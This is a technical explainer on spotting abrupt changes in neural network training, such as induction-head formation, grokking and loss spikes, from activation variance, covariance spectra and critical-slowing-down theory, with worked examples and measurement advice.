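# Detecting phase transitions in neural network training from the variance and covariance of activations

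## What changes abruptly in training, and what the screens measure

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Training sets the weights through a long series of small corrections, and on average the network improves smoothly. Sometimes, though, it changes a lot in a short stretch of training. It may acquire a new ability, begin to handle examples it had been getting wrong, or break down. Researchers often call these changes phase transitions, the term physicists use for changes such as melting and boiling. One proposal for detecting them, perhaps ahead of time, is to record the numbers the network computes internally and track how widely they vary and how much they vary together. Researchers in ecology and climate science already look for growing fluctuations before a collapse.

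### Steps, loss and checkpoints

At each training step, the network processes a batch of examples, a formula called the loss measures how bad its answers were, and an optimization algorithm adjusts the weights slightly in a direction that should lower the loss. A language model is a network that predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its loss on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 nats (the unit of loss) for a probability of one half and 1.39 nats for one quarter. The training loss is the average over the batch.

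A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment of training. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, released sixteen language models with 154 checkpoints of each. Each training step covered 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, about 2.1 million tokens in all, and a full run took 143,000 steps. They saved each model before training, after 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 steps, and at every thousandth step. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, looked in five of the Pythia runs for the ability to copy repeated text. It was absent at 1.07 billion tokens and well developed at the next checkpoint, at about 2.1 billion, so the checkpoints were too far apart to show it forming.

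### Three events worth catching

That copying ability depends on induction heads. An attention head is a part of a language model that brings information from earlier positions in a text to the current one, and an induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated sequence by copying what followed its earlier occurrence. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the probability of "sat". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) found in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that these heads form abruptly, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. In the same window, the benefit of a longer context (the model's loss at the 50th token minus its loss at the 500th) rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, while the overall loss curve showed only a small bump. According to *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), induction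 heads form very early at any model size, provided the model has several attention heads and at least two layers.

Grokking is generalization that arrives long after a network has fitted its training examples. For example, a small network trained on clock-face addition, where 9 + 5 = 2, soon answers every training problem correctly but stays near chance on problems it has not seen. Many training steps later, its accuracy on the unseen problems rises steeply. The training loss is little help in detecting this change because it is already low long before the rise. According to *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026), OpenAI researchers first reported grokking in 2022, in a two-layer network trained on this kind of arithmetic. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that grokking occurs almost exclusively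 in such closed domains, though general-purpose language models have shown something similar.

A loss spike is a sudden rise in the training loss. For example, the loss of a large run might fall gradually to 2.3 and then jump to 5 within a few dozen steps. It may come back down by itself, or it may stay high, in which case engineers have to restart the run from an earlier checkpoint. Anyone watching the loss can see a spike as it happens, so a screen for spikes is useful only if it gives a warning beforehand.

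The case for a screen is different for new abilities, because the loss is an average and can fall smoothly even when the loss on some examples drops suddenly. Barez and colleagues cite a model in which a network learns abilities one at a time, each perhaps abruptly, but the overall loss still looks smooth because some abilities matter for many training examples and others for few. A test for one ability will show the jump, but someone must first think of that ability and write the test, which is a problem when the worry is a hazardous capability nobody anticipated. Computing statistics on a network's activations requires only the network and some inputs, without correct answers or a test for the capability.

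However, such a statistic can detect a reorganization without identifying what changed. It can also respond to the wrong thing. One of Howe's label-free signals mostly picked up the experimenter's own intervention.

### Activations, variance and covariance

A network computes in layers, each using the output of the layers before it. An activation is the number that one unit outputs for a given input, and the activations of a layer together form a vector. The smallest Pythia model has 6 layers and vectors with 512 entries, and the largest has 36 layers and vectors with 5,120 entries. In a language model, every token of a text has its own vector at every layer.

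An activation depends on both the weights and the input, so seeing what training has done to the weights requires holding the inputs fixed. Analysts do this with a probe set, a fixed set of inputs that they pass through every checkpoint. Olsson and colleagues used 10,000 tokens, each from a different text, but recorded the loss on each token rather than the activations.

Consider a layer of two units and a probe set of four inputs. At checkpoints A and B the units give these activations:

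| Probe input | Unit 1 at A and at B | Unit 2 at A | Unit 2 at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| second | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| third | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| fourth | 5 | 2 | 4 |

Every column has a mean of 3. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean; for unit 1 it is (4 + 1 + 1 + 4)/4 = 2.5. Unit 2 outputs the same four distances in another order, so its variance is also 2.5, at both checkpoints. (Statisticians often divide by three here instead of four, which alters the numbers but not the comparison.)

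The covariance of two units is the average product of their distances from their means. At checkpoint A the products are −2, 2, 2 and −2, and the covariance is 0: a high output from unit 1 gives no hint, on a straight-line reckoning, of what unit 2 outputs. At checkpoint B the products are 2, 2, 2 and 2, and the covariance is 2. The activation covariance matrix collects all these numbers, with variances on the diagonal and covariances off it:

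- at A, rows (2.5, 0) and (0, 2.5)
- at B, rows (2.5, 2) and (2, 2.5)

Each input can be plotted as a point, with unit 1 on the horizontal axis and unit 2 on the vertical. At A the four points spread equally in all directions, and at B they lie close to the rising diagonal. The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are the variances along the principal directions of this cloud. At A they are both 2.5, and at B they are 4.5 along the diagonal and 0.5 across it. The total is 5 both times. An analyst who tracked only the variance of each unit would see no change between the two checkpoints, although the units had gone from varying independently to nearly duplicating each other.

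A measure of shape alone can also miss a change. Doubling every activation multiplies all variances and covariances by four but leaves the shape of the cloud unchanged, which is why people track both scale and shape. With 512 units there are 130,816 distinct covariances, so most screens reduce the eigenvalue spectrum to a single number such as the effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions in which the activations vary.

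### Variance across inputs, steps and seeds

The example computed variance across inputs at one checkpoint. A unit's activation also depends on the training step and on the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the initial weights. Researchers also use "variance" for two different measurements, the variance across training steps and the variance across seeds, each taken with the other two factors held constant.

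Variance across inputs measures how strongly the unit distinguishes between inputs at a given moment.

The analyst measures variance across training steps by feeding the network the same input at step 10,000, step 10,001 and so on, and recording how much the activation fluctuates. The theory of critical slowing down concerns this variance, and holds that fluctuations grow as a stable state loses its stability. The analyst must record activations frequently, because copies of the network saved a thousand steps apart cannot show how quickly a disturbance of a few steps dies away. The analyst must also account for trends, since an activation that climbs steadily has a large variance over any window even if it doesn't fluctuate. *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (Hennick and Corlouer) uses this kind of variation over a sliding window of steps, but measures it in the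 losses on a probe set rather than in activations.

Measuring variance across seeds requires training the same network many times, which rules it out for anyone who can afford only one large run. High variance across seeds can also reflect only a difference in timing. Howe trained 30 small language models that differed only in their seeds, and the copying ability arrived at steps ranging from 5,650 to 7,400. Between those steps, some runs had the ability and others didn't, so any measurement tied to it would vary widely across runs even if it did not fluctuate within any single run. Barez and colleagues note that attention heads start out interchangeable, so head 3 in one run need not correspond to head 3 in another. The same is true of the units in a layer, so comparisons across seeds have to use outputs, or summaries that ignore the order of the units.

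The three can move in opposite directions. A unit's responses to different probe inputs may grow further apart while its response to each input becomes steadier from step to step, so the claim that "variance rises before the transition" is incomplete unless it specifies what varied.

### After, during or before

A screen can support the claim that a change has happened, is happening, or is coming, and each claim requires more evidence than the one before. To show that a change has happened, the analyst can use data from the whole run, including data recorded after the change. Most published evidence is retrospective in this way. Barez and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which researchers work out the finished mechanism at the end of training, devise a measure from it, and compute that measure on the earlier checkpoints. Nobody could have used the measure during that run, because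 it depends on knowing the finished mechanism.

A claim that a change is happening must rest only on data up to the present. A claim that a change is coming also requires the alarm to precede the event, with each dated by a stated rule. The lead time is the interval between them. This difference is easy to miss if one checks only whether alarms and events are correlated. In Howe's 30 runs, a threshold on the training loss, which Howe calls a nowcast, ordered the runs by arrival time just as well as a threshold on an attention head's score, but its median lead time was 50 steps, compared with 975 for the attention head.

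Whether an alarm counts as early also depends on the event it is compared with. In grokking on modular arithmetic, the mechanism that eventually generalizes grows gradually during the long plateau, while the network still relies on memorized answers. A statistic that responds to this growth gives advance notice of the jump in accuracy, but it also detects a change already under way inside the network. A lead time therefore means little unless its author says which event it is measured against.

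### The physicist's phase transition and the looser one

In physics, a phase is a regime of stable large-scale behavior, such as ice or liquid water. Changing a control parameter, such as temperature, moves the system from one phase to another, and an order parameter is a quantity that distinguishes the phases. In a first-order transition the order parameter jumps, as density does when water boils. In a second-order transition it changes continuously from zero, as the magnetization of iron does when the metal cools through its critical temperature. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes how these terms came to be applied to neural networks, with training time, learning rate or model size as the control parameter and a quantity such as accuracy on unseen data as the order parameter.

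Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, explain the difference with a landscape whose lowest point is the state that the system adopts. Let m be the order parameter and let the height of the landscape be

S(m) = (r/2)m² + (u/4)m⁴, with u positive.

When r is positive, the landscape has one valley, at m = 0. This valley flattens as r falls towards zero, and once r is negative there are two valleys, at m = ±√(−r/u), which move apart continuously from zero. This is a second-order transition, and fluctuations grow as the valley flattens. A first-order transition needs a landscape that already has two separate valleys. The system switches when the other valley becomes deeper, and the valley it leaves need not have flattened. Crossovers are rapid but smooth changes that are not strictly transitions.

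Strictly, a phase transition exists only in the limit of an infinitely large system; in a finite one, the change is smooth. Theorists can take that limit for simplified networks, as Lavie and colleagues did for a single attention layer that learns to copy the previous token. They found a first-order jump with standard softmax attention, near 300 training sequences in their example, and a second-order transition followed by a crossover with a simplified linear form. However, their control parameter is the amount of training data. The theory gives the most probable solution for each amount, whether or not an optimizer would reach it, so it does not describe the course of a single run.

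In a real training run, the network is finite, its weights are still changing, and often nobody has identified an order parameter, so the term "phase transition" is used loosely. Olsson and colleagues use "phase change" by analogy with melting ice. Biderman and colleagues use the same phrase for a change much less like melting. In their models with 2.8 billion parameters or more, accuracy on a task began to correlate with the frequency of the relevant terms in the training data after 65,000 steps. Barez and colleagues use the term broadly for qualitative shifts in behavior or internal representations, without assuming that these are discontinuous or simultaneous. Such a change may resemble a second-order transition, a first-order transition or a crossover, but the argument from the flattening valley holds only for the second-order case.

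## Why fluctuations should grow before some transitions and not others

A model with one noisy variable makes the flattening-valley argument exact. Most of what can go wrong in applying it to a training run can be seen from its assumptions.

### One variable and a restoring force

Let x be the distance of some quantity from its resting value. A restoring force pulls x back at a rate proportional to the distance, and random kicks push it about:

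dx/dt = −kx + σξ(t)

Here k is the strength of the restoring force, ξ(t) is white noise (kicks that are independent from one moment to the next) and σ is the size of the kicks. A smooth system near a stable state follows this equation as long as the disturbances are small, because the force is then nearly proportional to the displacement. *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) derives the equation this way, with −k as the slope of the force at the resting point. In the landscape S(m) of the previous section, k equals r, the curvature at the bottom of the single valley.

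Without kicks, x shrinks as exp(−kt), so a disturbance takes a time of about 1/k to die away. With kicks, the variance V settles where gains and losses balance. Over a short time dt the restoring force multiplies x by (1 − k dt), which removes about 2kV dt from the variance, while the kicks add σ² dt. Setting the two equal gives

V = σ²/(2k).

The autocorrelation, which is the correlation between x now and x a time Δt later, is exp(−kΔt). With σ = 1 and Δt = 1:

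| k | Recovery time | Variance | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 5 | 0.90 |

This is critical slowing down. As k falls from 1 to 0.1 the variance rises tenfold, although the kicks are no stronger than before.

As a control parameter approaches its critical value, the variance rises, and most of the rise comes late. *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (Masuda, 2026) describes how the rate depends on the type of transition. When the resting state loses its stability to another state that passes through it or branches from it, the variance is inversely proportional to the remaining distance to the critical value. When the resting state meets an unstable state and both vanish (a fold), the variance is inversely proportional to the square root of that distance. Halfway to the critical value, the variance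 has therefore doubled in the first case but risen by only 41 percent in the second.

### Many variables

With several variables, k becomes a matrix. If the matrix is symmetric and the kicks are equally strong in all directions, each of its principal directions behaves like the single variable above, with variance σ²/(2kᵢ). When one kᵢ falls towards zero and the others stay fixed, one eigenvalue of the covariance matrix outgrows the rest.

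If ten units have every kᵢ equal to 1 and σ² = 2, all ten eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are 1. If k then falls to 0.1 along one direction to which all ten units contribute equally, that direction's eigenvalue rises to 10, its share of the total variance rises from 10 to 53 percent, and the participation ratio drops from 10 to 3.3. The variance of each unit rises only from 1 to 1.9, while the correlation between any two units rises from 0 to 0.47. Covariance is worth tracking because a drop in k shared by many units raises the variance along the dominant direction much more than the variance of any one unit.

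*Illusions of Criticality* (2024) shows that strongly asymmetric influences between variables can produce growing variance and slow recovery along one direction even when the system is not close to losing stability. Plain gradient descent does not have this problem because the curvature matrix of a loss is symmetric. Optimizers that add momentum, or that give every weight its own learning rate, generally have asymmetric update matrices, so the same problem can arise with them.

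With momentum, the choice of which variable to measure also matters. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) treats a system with inertia and friction, in which the position shows the expected slowing down, but the autocorrelation of the velocity approaches a value that depends only on friction. By analogy, someone who recorded the change in the weights at each step, instead of the weights, could miss the slowing.

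### The same derivation for gradient descent

Stochastic gradient descent, the basic training algorithm, estimates the slope of the loss from a random batch of examples. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature h, the slope at distance w from the bottom is hw, and the batch adds an error of variance s². A step with learning rate η therefore multiplies w by (1 − ηh) and adds noise of variance η²s². The variance stops changing when V = (1 − ηh)²V + η²s², so

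V = ηs²/(h(2 − ηh)), or about ηs²/(2h) when ηh is small.

Liu, Ziyin and Ueda (2020), in *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derived the exact formula together with versions for momentum and for Adam, a widely used optimizer. *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026) gives an equivalent result and its range of validity, ηh between 0 and 2. Curvature now plays the part of k, but the learning rate appears in the formula too. With s² = 1:

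| Situation | η | h | Variance | Recovery time in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.1 | 1 | 0.053 | 10 |
| Curvature falls tenfold | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 100 |
| Learning rate falls tenfold | 0.01 | 1 | 0.005 | 100 |
| Both fall tenfold | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.050 | 1,000 |

If the learning rate and the curvature both fall tenfold, the variance therefore stays the same, and someone watching only the variance would miss the loss of curvature. A tenfold cut in the learning rate also makes recovery take ten times as many steps even when the curvature has not changed, which raises the autocorrelation and can be mistaken for a sign of an approaching transition. Both problems can arise in ordinary training, because schedules commonly raise the learning rate at the start of a run and lower it later. Batch size also affects the variance, because s² is inversely proportional to batch size. Park, Lucini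 and Aarts (2025), in *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent*, accordingly treat the ratio of learning rate to batch size as the temperature of training. Within this simple model, an analyst can correct for learning rate and batch size by dividing the variance by that ratio and measuring time as steps multiplied by learning rate.

In the exact formula, the variance also grows without limit as ηh approaches 2, because each step overshoots the bottom by nearly as much as the last one did. Rising variance alone therefore doesn't show whether a valley is flattening or has become too steep for the learning rate. At η = 0.1, for example, curvatures of 1 and 19 both give a variance of 0.053. The autocorrelation from one step to the next distinguishes the two cases, since it is 0.9 in the gentle valley and −0.9 in the steep one.

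This argument is about weights, but the screens use activations. When fluctuations are small, an activation on a fixed input changes in proportion to changes in the weights it depends on. Fluctuations along a soft direction therefore show up in the activation only to the extent that moving along that direction changes it. The loss may be flat in some direction because moving that way hardly changes the network's outputs on any input, in which case even large weight fluctuations along it barely affect those outputs.

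### The assumptions against real training

The derivation makes five assumptions, none of which fits neural network training well: the resting state is stable, conditions change slowly compared with the recovery time, the noise has constant strength, disturbances are small, and the time between observations is shorter than the recovery time.

Weights seldom settle during training. Kühn and Rosenow (2023), in *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent*, trained a small image classifier for 100 epochs (passes through the training data), then recorded its weights for 20 more at a constant learning rate. The network already classified every training example correctly, but its weights kept drifting in a roughly straight line, and Kühn and Rosenow had to subtract this drift before they could measure any fluctuations. Over longer stretches, the drift was no longer straight. The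 assumption that weights have settled is most likely to hold late in training, as in this experiment. It is less likely to hold when induction heads form, because they form early, while the loss is still falling.

If conditions change too fast, the variance lags behind. While k is changing, V follows dV/dt = σ² − 2kV. *Warning signs for non-Markovian bifurcations* (2021) uses a form of this equation for slowly drifting systems. Suppose that at η = 0.01 the curvature k drops at once from 1 to 0.1. The variance then takes about 350 steps to complete half of its rise, so a transition that takes fewer steps will end before the warning has developed.

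The most doubtful assumption is that the noise stays constant. Masuda points out that slowly strengthening noise makes variance rise steadily even when no transition is near. In neural networks, the noise may instead shrink with the curvature, because near a minimum the batch noise in each direction is often roughly proportional to the curvature in that direction. Liu and colleagues put s² = ah into their formula, where a is a constant, and obtained V = aη/(2 − ηh). When ηh is small, V is approximately aη/2, which doesn't depend on the curvature h, so the variance gives no warning even though recovery still slows.

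Kühn and Rosenow found that variance can be smaller in flatter directions, which is a worse problem for the screen. When training uses every example exactly once per epoch, the batch errors over an epoch sum to nearly zero. In a steep direction, the effect of each error on the weights fades before later errors can offset it, but in a flat direction it lasts long enough to be cancelled. Below a crossover curvature, about 0.43 in their experiment, the variance fell almost in proportion to the curvature, and the recovery time stopped growing. In that range, a flattening valley would make the fluctuations smaller. The crossover is inversely proportional to the number of batches in an epoch, so the effect should matter much less for a language model that sees most of its data once.

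*How neural networks find generalizable solutions* (2020) had already reported larger fluctuations in steeper directions across several batch sizes and learning rates, although Kühn and Rosenow warn that choosing directions from the recorded path of the weights, as it did, itself creates artifacts. Gross, Raulf and Räth (2023), in *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks*, derived the same pattern for a two-layer linear network. These results compare different directions late in training and don't follow a single direction as it softens, which a warning depends on. Still, they give little reason to expect σ²/(2k) to carry over unchanged.

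The size of the disturbances matters because the linear approximation fails near the transition, where the signal should be strongest. As r approaches zero, the m⁴ term in the landscape S(m) dominates and keeps the variance finite. *Early warning signs of critical transitions* (2023) considers heavy-tailed noise, in which rare, very large disturbances keep the variance from converging, and notes that an analyst could mistake chance increases in the variance for a warning.

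If recovery time rises from 10 steps to 100, checkpoints 1,000 steps apart will show almost no trace of the change. Recording more often only partly solves this, because once recovery takes 1,000 steps, a window of 5,000 steps contains just a handful of independent values. In the simulations of *A mathematical framework for critical transitions* (2011), autocorrelation rose on average as the transition approached, but it fluctuated so much that a single path, which is all a large training run provides, could lead to the wrong conclusion.

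### Jumps between two valleys

To see how a first-order transition can come without warning, let

S(m) = m⁴/4 − m²/2 − bm,

where b tilts the landscape to the right. At b = 0 the valleys lie at m = −1 and m = 1 and are equally deep. Any positive b makes the right-hand valley the deeper one, so the transition is at b = 0. The curvature of the left-hand valley there is 2, and nothing happens to it as b passes through zero. A system in that valley fluctuates exactly as before until a run of kicks carries it over the ridge.

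The left-hand valley disappears in a fold at b = 0.385. Its curvature is still 1.32 at b = 0.2, so the variance has risen by only about half when the system is halfway to the fold. Whether there is a warning therefore depends on the noise, because the system shows the slowing if weak noise lets it stay in this valley almost until the fold, but shows little or no slowing if strong noise makes it leave early.

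Masuda simulated a two-valley system of this kind under weak noise. A test for accelerating growth in the variance gave a warning before the fold in all 100 runs, but it estimated the fold's location with only moderate accuracy. At each of up to 50 settings, the simulation held conditions fixed while it collected 100 samples, which no training run does.

Fluctuations can also shrink before a transition. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (2019) describes valleys that narrow before a switch, which lowers both variance and autocorrelation. Screening only for increases would miss these transitions.

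### Escape from a saddle

A saddle is a point where the loss is flat but can still decrease in some direction, like the top of a mountain pass. The clearest examples come from deep linear networks, which only multiply their input by a series of weight matrices. Suppose such a network starts from small weights and learns to imitate a fixed target matrix whose independent components differ in strength. It learns the components one after another, strongest first. Between one component and the next, the network stays close to a saddle and the loss plateaus.

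For two layers, let w be the amount of a component that the network has learned and a its full strength. Leaving out the noise,

dw/dt = 2w(a − w).

With a = 1 and a starting value of 0.001, w reaches one half at time 3.5 and takes only 2.2 units of time to go from 10 to 90 percent. A component of strength 0.5 with the same start is half learned at time 6.2. On the loss curve, each looks like an abrupt change after a long wait.

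Near w = 0, the equation is dw/dt = 2aw. The coefficient 2a is positive, so a small disturbance grows, whereas in a valley it would die away. The network was never in a stable state, so it has no restoring force that could weaken and give a signal. It also doesn't need an unusual kick to get out, as it would to move between two valleys.

Fluctuations do change during the escape. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, worked out how strongly batch noise kicks w at each stage. For two layers and noise-free labels, the variance of the kicks per unit of time is

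8(η/B)w²(a − w)²,

where B is the batch size. This is zero at the saddle and zero again once the network has learned the whole component. It peaks at w = a/2. In deeper networks the peak comes later, at 60 percent for four layers and close to two thirds for very many. The formula matched measurements on trained linear networks, even though these met its simplifying conditions only approximately.

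Corlouer and colleagues correctly conclude that the noise peaks before the network has fully learned the component, but by then the network has already learned at least half of it. When the network has learned one tenth of the component, the noise has only 13 percent of its peak variance. The peak is therefore evidence of a change in progress, and any advance notice must come from the earlier rise, which follows w itself. Computing this noise also requires the target's own components, which nobody knows for a real task. With enough noise in the labels, the peak disappears.

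How much this limits the theory of slowing down depends on how many abrupt changes in training are saddle escapes. Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner (2025), in *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, argue that saddles govern phase transitions in network learning generally, and report saddle-induced transitions between models that encode different sets of digits. If they are right, many of the changes a screen is supposed to catch do not come from a flattening valley.

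### An eigenvalue leaves the random bulk

Another theory doesn't involve stable states. A weight matrix W starts out random, so the eigenvalues of WWᵀ initially fill a continuous band called the bulk. Training adds a pattern to the matrix. While the pattern is weak, the largest eigenvalue sits at the edge of the bulk and its eigenvector is unrelated to the pattern. Once the pattern's strength passes a threshold, one eigenvalue separates from the bulk and its eigenvector begins to align with the pattern. This is called the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition.

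Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, calculated when it happens in a one-layer linear network that learns a target with a single component. Each step closes a fraction η of the gap between the weights and the target, so after t steps a fraction q = (1 − η)ᵗ remains. The eigenvalue separates when

q = 1/(1 + c^(1/4)g),

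where c is the number of rows of W divided by the number of columns, and g sets the scale of the initial random weights.

For c = 0.5, g = 1 and η = 0.01, separation occurs at about step 61. By then the gap has shrunk to 54 percent of its initial size, and the loss, which is proportional to the gap squared, has fallen to 30 percent of its initial value. With initial weights a tenth as large, separation occurs at about step 8, with 85 percent of the loss remaining. The timing depends heavily on how much randomness the pattern must exceed. The loss in this model falls smoothly, with no plateau or sudden drop, but the pattern becomes visible in the spectrum abruptly. The theory therefore offers a way to detect learning early, but only after it has begun.

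The size of the largest eigenvalue is a poor guide to when it separates from the bulk. In the example with g = 1, Park and colleagues' formulas give a largest eigenvalue of 2.9 at the start and 0.86 when it separates. It keeps falling to about 0.62 near step 104 before rising towards 1. The bulk shrinks faster, so the gap between the largest eigenvalue and the edge of the bulk is the sign to look for.

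The theorem concerns weights, but it also applies exactly to a linear layer's activations if the inputs are uncorrelated and have unit variance, because WWᵀ is then the covariance matrix of the layer's outputs across inputs. A screen that computes covariance over a probe set at a single checkpoint is therefore closer to this theory than to critical slowing down, which concerns fluctuations between training steps.

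Real layers do not meet the condition because their inputs are correlated. If the data vary mostly in one direction, an eigenvalue can stand apart from the others before any training. Park and colleagues found similar behavior in nonlinear networks and on real data, but again in the weights. The evidence for activations is more empirical. *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons* (2025) links neurons whose activity is correlated and finds that the network of links grows and then thins out early in training, in what it classifies as a second-order transition. The effect faded as the models became larger.

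## Measuring the activations and summarizing their covariance

To test any of these theories on activations, an analyst must choose which checkpoints to use, which inputs to run, where in the network to record, whether to rescale the activations and what numerical precision to use. Each choice can hide a transition or produce a false one. The analyst computes variance across inputs, separately at each checkpoint.

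### Which checkpoints

Researchers studying a released model can use only the checkpoints its makers saved, and the earliest may come late. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) compares three language models of similar size. One of them, OLMoE, has 7 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion per token.

| Model | First trained checkpoint (tokens) | Last checkpoint (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
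| Pythia 1B | 2 million | 300 billion |
| OLMo 1B | 2 billion | 3,048 billion |
| OLMoE | 20 billion | 5,117 billion |

OLMoE already had induction heads at its first checkpoint. They formed within the first 20 billion tokens, but nobody can tell from the released checkpoints whether this happened gradually or abruptly.

Wide spacing between checkpoints can also make a slow change look sudden. Xu counted the attention heads that attend strongly to the first token of a text regardless of its content. In OLMo 1B, their share rose from 7 to 70 percent between two neighboring checkpoints in the sample, which Xu calls a sharp phase transition. But those checkpoints are 147 billion tokens apart, about half the length of Pythia 1B's entire run, so the share could have risen steadily between them. Even Pythia's checkpoints are sometimes too far apart to show how fast a change was. In *A phase diagram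 for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) found an abrupt change in Pythia 1.4B between steps 256 and 512. There are no checkpoints between those steps, so the change could have taken anywhere from 1 to 256 steps.

Someone who controls the training run can avoid this problem by computing the statistics during the run, without saving the weights each time. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, did so every 200 steps in a small network and reported that it took under 1 percent of training time. The records can be tiny, and Song and colleagues need only four numbers per document and layer. However, an analyst who keeps only the summaries cannot later recompute them without a troublesome token.

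### Which inputs

The probe set can be ordinary text or inputs built for the purpose. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) used 15,000 web texts of up to 512 tokens. They found the same overall pattern with other datasets, sample sizes and text lengths. Song and colleagues used 96 long documents, divided equally among books, scientific papers and government reports.

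Training examples are convenient, but a network may have memorized them. Truong and colleagues used 512 training examples as their main probe set, then repeated the measurement with test examples. Their entropy measure, which runs from 0 to 1, differed between the two sets by only 0.0076 on average at the moment of generalization. This suggests that the choice of examples matters little for small arithmetic networks, but it may still matter for a language model that has seen some of its probe texts many times and others never.

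A new ability may barely change the variance of activations on ordinary text if few inputs call for it, and adding more ordinary text doesn't help. Suppose the ability shifts the activations by three standard deviations along some direction, but only on inputs that call for it. If these inputs make up a fraction f of the probe set, the shift adds 9f(1 − f) to a variance of 1. This is about 0.009 when f is one in a thousand, too little to notice, but 2.25 when f is one half.

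Xu's probe set for copying consists of 2,000 artificial sequences. In each, a random token A is followed by a random token B, and A appears again at the end, so a network that can copy will predict B. A probe set like this is far more sensitive than web text, but it works only for abilities that someone has thought to look for.

### Which layer and which token

In a language model, each layer adds its result to a running vector for every token, and these vectors together form the residual stream. Most whole-layer measurements use it. Li and colleagues took the last layer's vector for the last token of each text, because the model predicts the next word directly from that vector and the vector can contain information from the entire text. They found the same broad pattern in intermediate layers. Song and colleagues used almost all tokens and almost all layers, but left out the final layer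 because it is so closely tied to the vocabulary.

A covariance matrix computed from one token per text describes how texts differ from one another, while one computed from all the tokens of a single document describes how tokens differ within that document. Either kind of variation could change while the other stayed the same, so the "dimensions" from the two studies are not comparable.

An analyst can also record a smaller part of the network. Xu records the output of a single attention head at the position of the second A, which gives a much smaller matrix and lets the analyst attribute any change to that head.

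### Raw or normalized activations

Most current language models divide each token's vector by the root mean square of its entries before a layer uses it. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) points out that the layer's computation therefore depends much more on the vector's direction than on its length. This is a reason to normalize the activations in the same way before computing their covariance.

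The raw scale of the activations also depends on the optimizer's settings, which strengthens the argument. McClendon and colleagues continued a training run from near its peak activation scale, with and without weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step. The median size of an activation kept rising without weight decay, but with it fell by 11 percent at a constant learning rate and by 18 percent when the learning rate was also falling. If every activation shrank by 18 percent, all the variances would drop by about a third, even though the network had not reorganized.

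However, normalizing discards real changes of scale, which may matter for detecting loss spikes. Measuring both raw and normalized activations takes little more compute than measuring one, and a change that appears only in the raw activations is probably a change of scale.

### Numerical precision

Large models usually run in 16-bit arithmetic, which is accurate enough for producing text but can cause errors in covariances. In the common bfloat16 format, neighboring numbers between 512 and 1,024 are 4 apart, so a unit with values near 1,000 can fluctuate by 1 without changing the stored value. The older half-precision format has finer steps but cannot represent numbers above 65,504, so even the square of 256 is too large. It also cannot represent very small numbers. Xu had to use 32-bit arithmetic for Pythia's early checkpoints because some attention values were too small for half precision,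 which left the ratios computed from them undefined.

Even 32 bits may not be enough if the program computes the variance as the mean square minus the squared mean. For a unit with mean 1,000 and standard deviation 0.1, both terms are near a million, where consecutive 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.06 apart, so the subtraction loses the true variance of 0.01. Subtracting the mean from the activations first avoids most of this error. Song and colleagues ran their models in bfloat16 but computed the statistics in 64-bit arithmetic, as Truong and colleagues did for their covariances.

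### The formulas

Let zᵢ be the activation vector for input i, with N inputs and d units, and let z̄ be the mean vector. The covariance matrix is

Σ = (1/N) Σᵢ (zᵢ − z̄)(zᵢ − z̄)ᵀ.

The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, in order of size, are λ₁ to λ_d, and pₖ = λₖ/(λ₁ + … + λ_d) is the share of the variance along direction k. Some authors skip subtracting z̄. The mean vector then usually adds a large eigenvalue, roughly equal to its squared length, even though it doesn't vary across inputs.

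The entropy of the shares is H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ. It is largest when the variance is equal in all directions and zero when all the variance is in one direction. Most of the summaries in use are computed from H or directly from the eigenvalues. The table gives their values for the eigenvalues (3, 2, 2, 2, 1), before and after the first grows to 33.

| Summary | Formula | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
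| Total variance | Σₖ λₖ | 10 | 40 |
| Share of the largest eigenvalue | p₁ | 0.30 | 0.825 |
| Effective rank | exp(H) | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| Normalized spectral entropy | H/ln d | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| Participation ratio | (Σₖ λₖ)²/Σₖ λₖ² | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Decay exponent α | λₖ ∝ k^(−α) | 0.52 | 1.94 |

The effective rank fell by more than half because the variance along the first direction grew, while the other four directions kept exactly the same variance as before. An analyst who saw only the effective rank might conclude that the representation had been compressed. The total variance rules this out, because it would have fallen if the four directions had shrunk.

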